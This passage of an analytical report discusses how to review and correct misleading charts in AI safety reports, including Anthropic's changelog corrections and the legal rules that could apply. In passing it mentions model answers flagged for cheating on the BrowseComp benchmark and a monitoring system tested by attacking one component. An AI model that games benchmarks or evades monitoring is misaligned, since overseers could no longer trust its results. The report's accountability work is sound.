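Almost all of these complaints, and METR's main findings in October, concern omissions, the tests or the conclusions drawn from them. The charts could still have had faults, since none of the critics set out to measure them. The revised Mythos Preview card still contained the two mislabeled honesty charts, even though many experts had a reason to read the card. Evaluation experts may go straight to the hard questions and assume that somebody else has checked the captions.

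### One checklist for reviewers and another for the public

Members of the public often see a single chart on social media and look at it for a few seconds, so they need a short checklist they can use without the report. Professional reviewers need a longer one where they must record what they asked for, what they received and who could change what they wrote.

| Subject | For the public | For a reviewer |
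|---|---|---|
| Size of a difference | Read the printed numbers before comparing the bars | Write down the difference from the table before opening the chart, then measure the bars |
| Direction | Find out whether a high score is good or bad | Compare the metric's definition with the caption, the text and earlier reports |
| Uncertainty | Look for the number of tasks and be wary if it is small | Calculate the interval, using results for each task if the developer will share them |
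| Omissions | Check whether the chart shows the model with or without safeguards | Request the filter rules, excluded trials and all the versions tested, and list any refusals |
| Meaning of the test | Don't treat one chart as proof that a model is safe | Ask a specialist in the test to review the conclusion separately |
| Independence | Check who drew the chart | Disclose payment, investments, close personal ties and the developer's power to edit, redact or veto |

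Reviewers with different access should also report different things. An outsider who finds no sign of missing trials should write "not disclosed" rather than "none missing". An invited evaluator who has seen the run logs can write "none missing from the logs supplied" and name anything important that the developer redacted. An employee can also identify runs that never reached the logs, if the company allows it.

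This level of detail is possible for charts because most of the questions have definite answers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies' safety claims are not yet structured and standardized enough for outsiders to cleanly verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A reviewer can establish that a bar has the wrong height without resolving either problem. But the reviewer shouldn't combine that judgment with one about the model's safety, since readers could think the model is safe because its chart passed review.

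An accurate version of the chart may help the public more than even a good checklist, since it was the correction that worked best in tests by Wijnker and colleagues. A reviewer who finds a misleading decision chart should therefore publish the redrawn version next to the original, with the number of tasks in the caption, so that people who share the finding also share the correction.

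## Getting a faulty chart corrected: laws, reporting standards and corrections

Outside reviewers rely on the developer to correct a faulty chart, so their write-up has to let someone there quickly confirm the fault and see whether a safety conclusion depends on it. Several laws against misleading statements could apply to a safety report, but none of those covering AI developers mentions charts. Most corrections so far have been voluntary.

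### Writing up a finding

A report of a fault should give:

1. the document, its version date, and the section and page;
2. the fault, in one sentence, without a guess about motive;
3. the evidence, such as a table or a later report that contradicts the chart;
4. a corrected chart made from the developer's published numbers;
5. the conclusion that relies on the chart, and whether it changes.

The corrected chart should show the same models and change only the fault, because any other change gives the developer something else to dispute. If the original has no printed values and the reviewer had to measure the bars, the report should state the likely measurement error.

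This is how an entry could look for the mislabeled false-premise chart in Anthropic's April card:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | System card for Claude Mythos Preview, version with the changelog of April 8, 2026 |
| Location | Section 4.3.3.3, "False premises", starting on page 96 |
| Fault | The caption calls the values a dishonesty rate, but they appear to be an honesty rate |
| Evidence | The text below the chart describes Mythos Preview as the most consistent model, and the June 2026 card labels the same kind of chart as an honesty rate |
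| Corrected chart | The same bars, labeled "Honesty rate (higher is better)": Mythos Preview 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 76.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 56.7% |
| Conclusion affected | Mythos Preview is Anthropic's best-aligned model so far |
| Does it change? | No, the corrected chart supports it |
| Request | Check the caption against the raw results, correct it and list the change in the changelog |

The entry reports 80 percent honesty rather than converting it to 20 percent dishonesty. Subtracting from 100 could overstate the dishonesty rate, because a model that believed the false premise both times was mistaken, not dishonest.

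California's SB 53 gives outsiders somewhere to send such an entry, because it requires a developer's report on a new model to include a way to contact the company. The law doesn't require the company to reply.

### What Anthropic corrected in 2026

Anthropic lists corrections near the front of its revised reports. The table covers six documents from the first half of 2026.

| Document | First published | Changelog entries | Examples of changes |
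|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 card | Early February | February 6, 10 and 17, March 6 | Four benchmark scores, the wording of a safety commitment |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 card | February 17 | March 6 | Two benchmark scores |
| Mythos Preview card | April 7 | April 8 | A misattributed quotation, an outside group's findings |
| Mythos Preview risk update | April 7 | April 10 | The scope of claims about risk and testing |
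| Claude Opus 4.8 card | May 28 | June 3 | The description of a token limit |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | June 9 | June 11 | Model names on figures, the description of a safeguard |

The gaps between publication and correction range from one day to about a month, but they don't show how fast Anthropic responds to a complaint. The changelogs rarely explain how an error was found, and they never give the date it was found. Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cards on the same day for the same reason, although it had published one well before the other.

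That reason was an improved method of detecting cheating on BrowseComp, the web search test. For Opus 4.6, the new method flagged three more answers, and Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent in two figures. It marked the three answers wrong instead of rerunning the test, and rechecked only the best-scoring configuration. One of the two figures shows how the score changes with computing effort, and only its highest point reflects the stricter method. The effect is probably tiny, but worth mentioning in the caption.

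Readers can check these corrections with arithmetic. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each is worth about 0.08 points, and three wrong answers account for the whole drop of 0.24. The figures in one of the Sonnet 4.6 corrections are inconsistent by one answer. Anthropic reported that the new method flagged 11 answers from a team of agents, and that 5 of those problems were still correct after a rerun. Losing the other six should have lowered the score by 0.47 points, but it fell from 82.62 to 82.07 percent, a drop of 0.55 points, or seven answers. The difference is too small to matter here, but the same check could expose a larger mistake.

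Some changes of wording mattered more for safety than any of these scores, and a reviewer who checks only the numbers in a changelog would miss them. Anthropic revised its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview three days after publication to clarify that it had tested a monitoring system by attacking one key component, not the full system. In the Opus 4.6 card, it changed a commitment covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to cover "all future frontier models", saying that this matched the original promise.

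Anthropic has also raised a risk rating it had published. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's first risk report, from February 2026, overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic changed its rating of the risk its models posed that February from "very low" to low, and wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The correction appeared in a later report, so someone who reads only the original would need a notice there to learn of it.

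### Finding the old version

A correction is easier to check if the earlier version is still available. At least three versions of the Opus 4.6 card have appeared at separate web addresses: one without a changelog, one with entries up to February 10, and one with the March corrections. The latest changelog doesn't link to the earlier copies. Even after its March update, the Sonnet 4.6 card links to a superseded copy of the Opus card with the old BrowseComp score.

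Outside archives help, but they can miss changes to charts. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks revisions to companies' documents, counted 251 changed sentences between two July versions of the Claude Sonnet 5 card. According to its summary, these included many changes to spacing, punctuation and page breaks, with no apparent change to the safety findings. Comparing sentences can't reveal a redrawn bar, so a reviewer should save the PDF when reporting a fault and later compare the old and new pages as images.

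Other developers seem to make it harder to trace corrections. OpenAI publishes addenda to its system cards, but these mainly report on new versions of a model or product. It also left the faulty GPT-5 slides in its launch video. Some Google DeepMind model cards carry the date of the last update, but readers can't tell from the date what changed. A dated list of changes with a link to each old version would take either company very little effort.

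### Laws that could apply to a chart

Four sets of rules could apply to a misleading chart: California's SB 53, the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI, New York's RAISE Act, and US securities law, particularly Rule 10b-5, which prohibits fraud.

| Rules | Words or provision that could apply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" | In force since January 1, 2026 |
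| EU AI Act and code | Fines for giving regulators "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" on request | In force, with enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | A ban on false or misleading statements, modeled on California's | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Rule 10b-5 | "untrue statement of a material fact", or an omission that makes a statement misleading | In force |

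None of them has yet produced a well-known case about a chart in a safety report.

SB 53 is the law that best fits a faulty chart. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives the text, which also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk and, for large developers, whether it follows its own safety framework. Large developers that break the rule face a civil penalty, according to a California Legislature analysis. A developer that redacts part of a required document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore compare a published chart with the evidence the developer removed.

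The EU code is voluntary, but developers that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including evaluation results. That report is separate from the public system card, so a misleading public chart might not break the code if the office received accurate numbers. Signatories also agree to run rigorous evaluations, but the code has no rules for charting the results.

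Securities law applies when a misleading statement could affect investors. It became more relevant to AI safety reports in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Alphabet and Meta were already listed. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5(b) has to show that the company intended to deceive or was reckless, which would be hard to do over a mistyped label. The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that an omission violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes the company's other statements misleading. A developer could therefore be at greater legal risk for charting only its reassuring results than for publishing none.

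A model's launch post may also count as advertising. The law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Misleading Advertising* warns that US advertisers are responsible for every reasonable interpretation of a graph, including messages they didn't intend. This could help a competitor or regulator object to a truncated axis in a launch post without proving that the developer meant to mislead.

### When an error is material

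In securities cases, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The section of SB 53 on false statements doesn't define "materially", so a court might adapt this test. The court would also have to connect the chart to catastrophic risk. The act's definition of that term, reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

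Most of the errors found so far would probably fail this test. A difference of a quarter of a point on a search benchmark would not change anyone's view of catastrophic risk. The "dishonesty" caption concerned a more serious subject, but it made the model look worse than it was, and the text beside it was correct.

An error in the hacking chart in the Fable 5 launch post would matter more, because Anthropic relied on the chart in deciding to release the model. A developer might offer a similar chart as proof that its safeguards work, but leave out the trials in which they failed. If those trials showed that the public could use the model to attack power grids, the omission would very likely be material.

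SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably cover an honest mistake in drawing a chart. If the developer received a clear report of the mistake and then repeated the chart in its next system card, it would find it harder to argue that the chart was reasonable or published in good faith. This is a reason to send the finding to the company's official contact and keep a dated copy.

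### The US rule on graphs in drug advertisements

Under US regulations, a prescription drug advertisement may be misleading if its graphs or tables "distort or misrepresent the relationships, trends, differences, or changes" in the data (21 CFR 202.1, as published on Lexaris). The regulation's example is a graph that misleads because its axes have no labels.

The graph rule is on a list of features that *may* make an advertisement misleading. A stricter list, of features that do make it misleading, includes misleading headlines and pictures, selecting information to make a drug look safer, and using a finding of "no significant difference" to hide a possible real difference. A rule like the last one would be useful for safety reports, where a developer may argue from a small test that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one.

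The FDA can object to a graph because of the evidence behind it, not only because of how it was drawn. In 2025 it criticized a web page for the cancer drug Lytgobi because the evidence didn't support the page's claims. The page included a graph of how long patients lived without their disease getting worse. According to Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities* (2026), the graph had labels on both axes, and the page gave a confidence interval for the median.

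An earlier letter concerned a brochure for Breztri, a lung disease drug. Mondaq's *OPDP Comes Out Swinging With a Warning Letter on Unsubstantiated Efficacy* reports that the FDA objected to a headline and graph and found that the brochure's disclaimers weren't enough to correct the misleading impression. By that standard, an AI developer couldn't assume that a note in the caption makes up for a misleading axis.

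Studies of compliance suggest that a rule alone doesn't prevent distorted charts. In 1999, 36 percent of the 74 graphs in drug advertisements in ten US medical journals distorted the numbers, even though a ban on numerical distortion was already in place. Only 4 percent showed confidence intervals. A later FDA-funded analysis of 140 tables and charts in advertisements from 2009 onward reported no distortion or errors. It used a different kind of sample and its own measures of quality, so the two results don't prove that compliance improved.

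*Adherence of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals to FDA Guidelines* (Korenstein, Keyhani and colleagues, 2011) checked 83 advertisements from November 2008 against 21 FDA criteria. Only 15 met all of them, 41 clearly broke at least one, and the other 27 lacked the information needed to decide. Eight had misleading headlines or images, such as a healthy-looking man windsurfing in an advertisement for a drug that treats advanced lung cancer. The study's categories don't include distorted graphs, so it provides no direct evidence about the graph rule.

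Weak enforcement may explain some of the poor compliance. The FDA office responsible had a budget of $9 million in 2008, while the industry spent $58 billion on marketing. Korenstein and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect the office to review every advertisement. The FDA later asked doctors to report misleading advertisements. The number of enforcement letters also varies greatly with political priorities. The law firm Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2026) counts five in 2024 and more than 60 at once in September 2025.

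The drug rules also let a company submit an advertisement to the FDA for comment before publishing it. If the FDA approves the advertisement and later changes its mind, the company gets reasonable time to correct it. An AI regulator could offer the same review for decision charts, and this would catch some errors before a model is released.

### What reporting standards leave out

Standards for AI evaluations mostly concern the test and its results. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reports on chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to describe the test items, grading, model version, safeguards and elicitation effort. It also asks them to report the uncertainty in the scores and what results would have changed their conclusion. The EvalEval Coalition's evaluation cards present information about a test in a standard format, which makes gaps easier to notice.

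In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. It asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details of their methods and avoid claims that go beyond the results. Like STREAM, the guidance is voluntary.

The table compares these standards with the drug rules, using the six checks for safety charts.

| Check | Related fault in the drug rules | STREAM and the NIST draft |
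|---|---|---|
| Decision charts | Evidence that doesn't support the claim | Ask developers to explain or qualify their conclusions |
| Agreement | Graphs that misrepresent differences | Little or nothing |
| Axes | Missing labels that create a misleading impression | Little or nothing |
| Chart type and uncertainty | Averages without the range of variation | Cover uncertainty, but not the type of chart |
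| Omissions | Information selected to make a drug look safer | Cover test settings, but not a full list of unpublished tests |
| Trends | Unsound findings from statistics applied after the fact | Little on choosing models or breakpoints |

A developer could follow STREAM closely and still publish a chart with a bar of the wrong height, but simple rules could address this. In nonbinding guidance from 2023, the FDA recommended that companies label axes and make differences in bar height proportional to differences in value, according to the law firm King & Spalding. An AI standard could adopt both recommendations almost unchanged.

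Requiring proportional bars wouldn't prevent every misleading axis, because the differences in length between truncated bars are still proportional to the differences in value. The standard would also need to make developers disclose the baseline and provide a downloadable table of the plotted numbers. With the table, anyone could redraw the chart over another range, and a developer correcting an error could show which values had changed.
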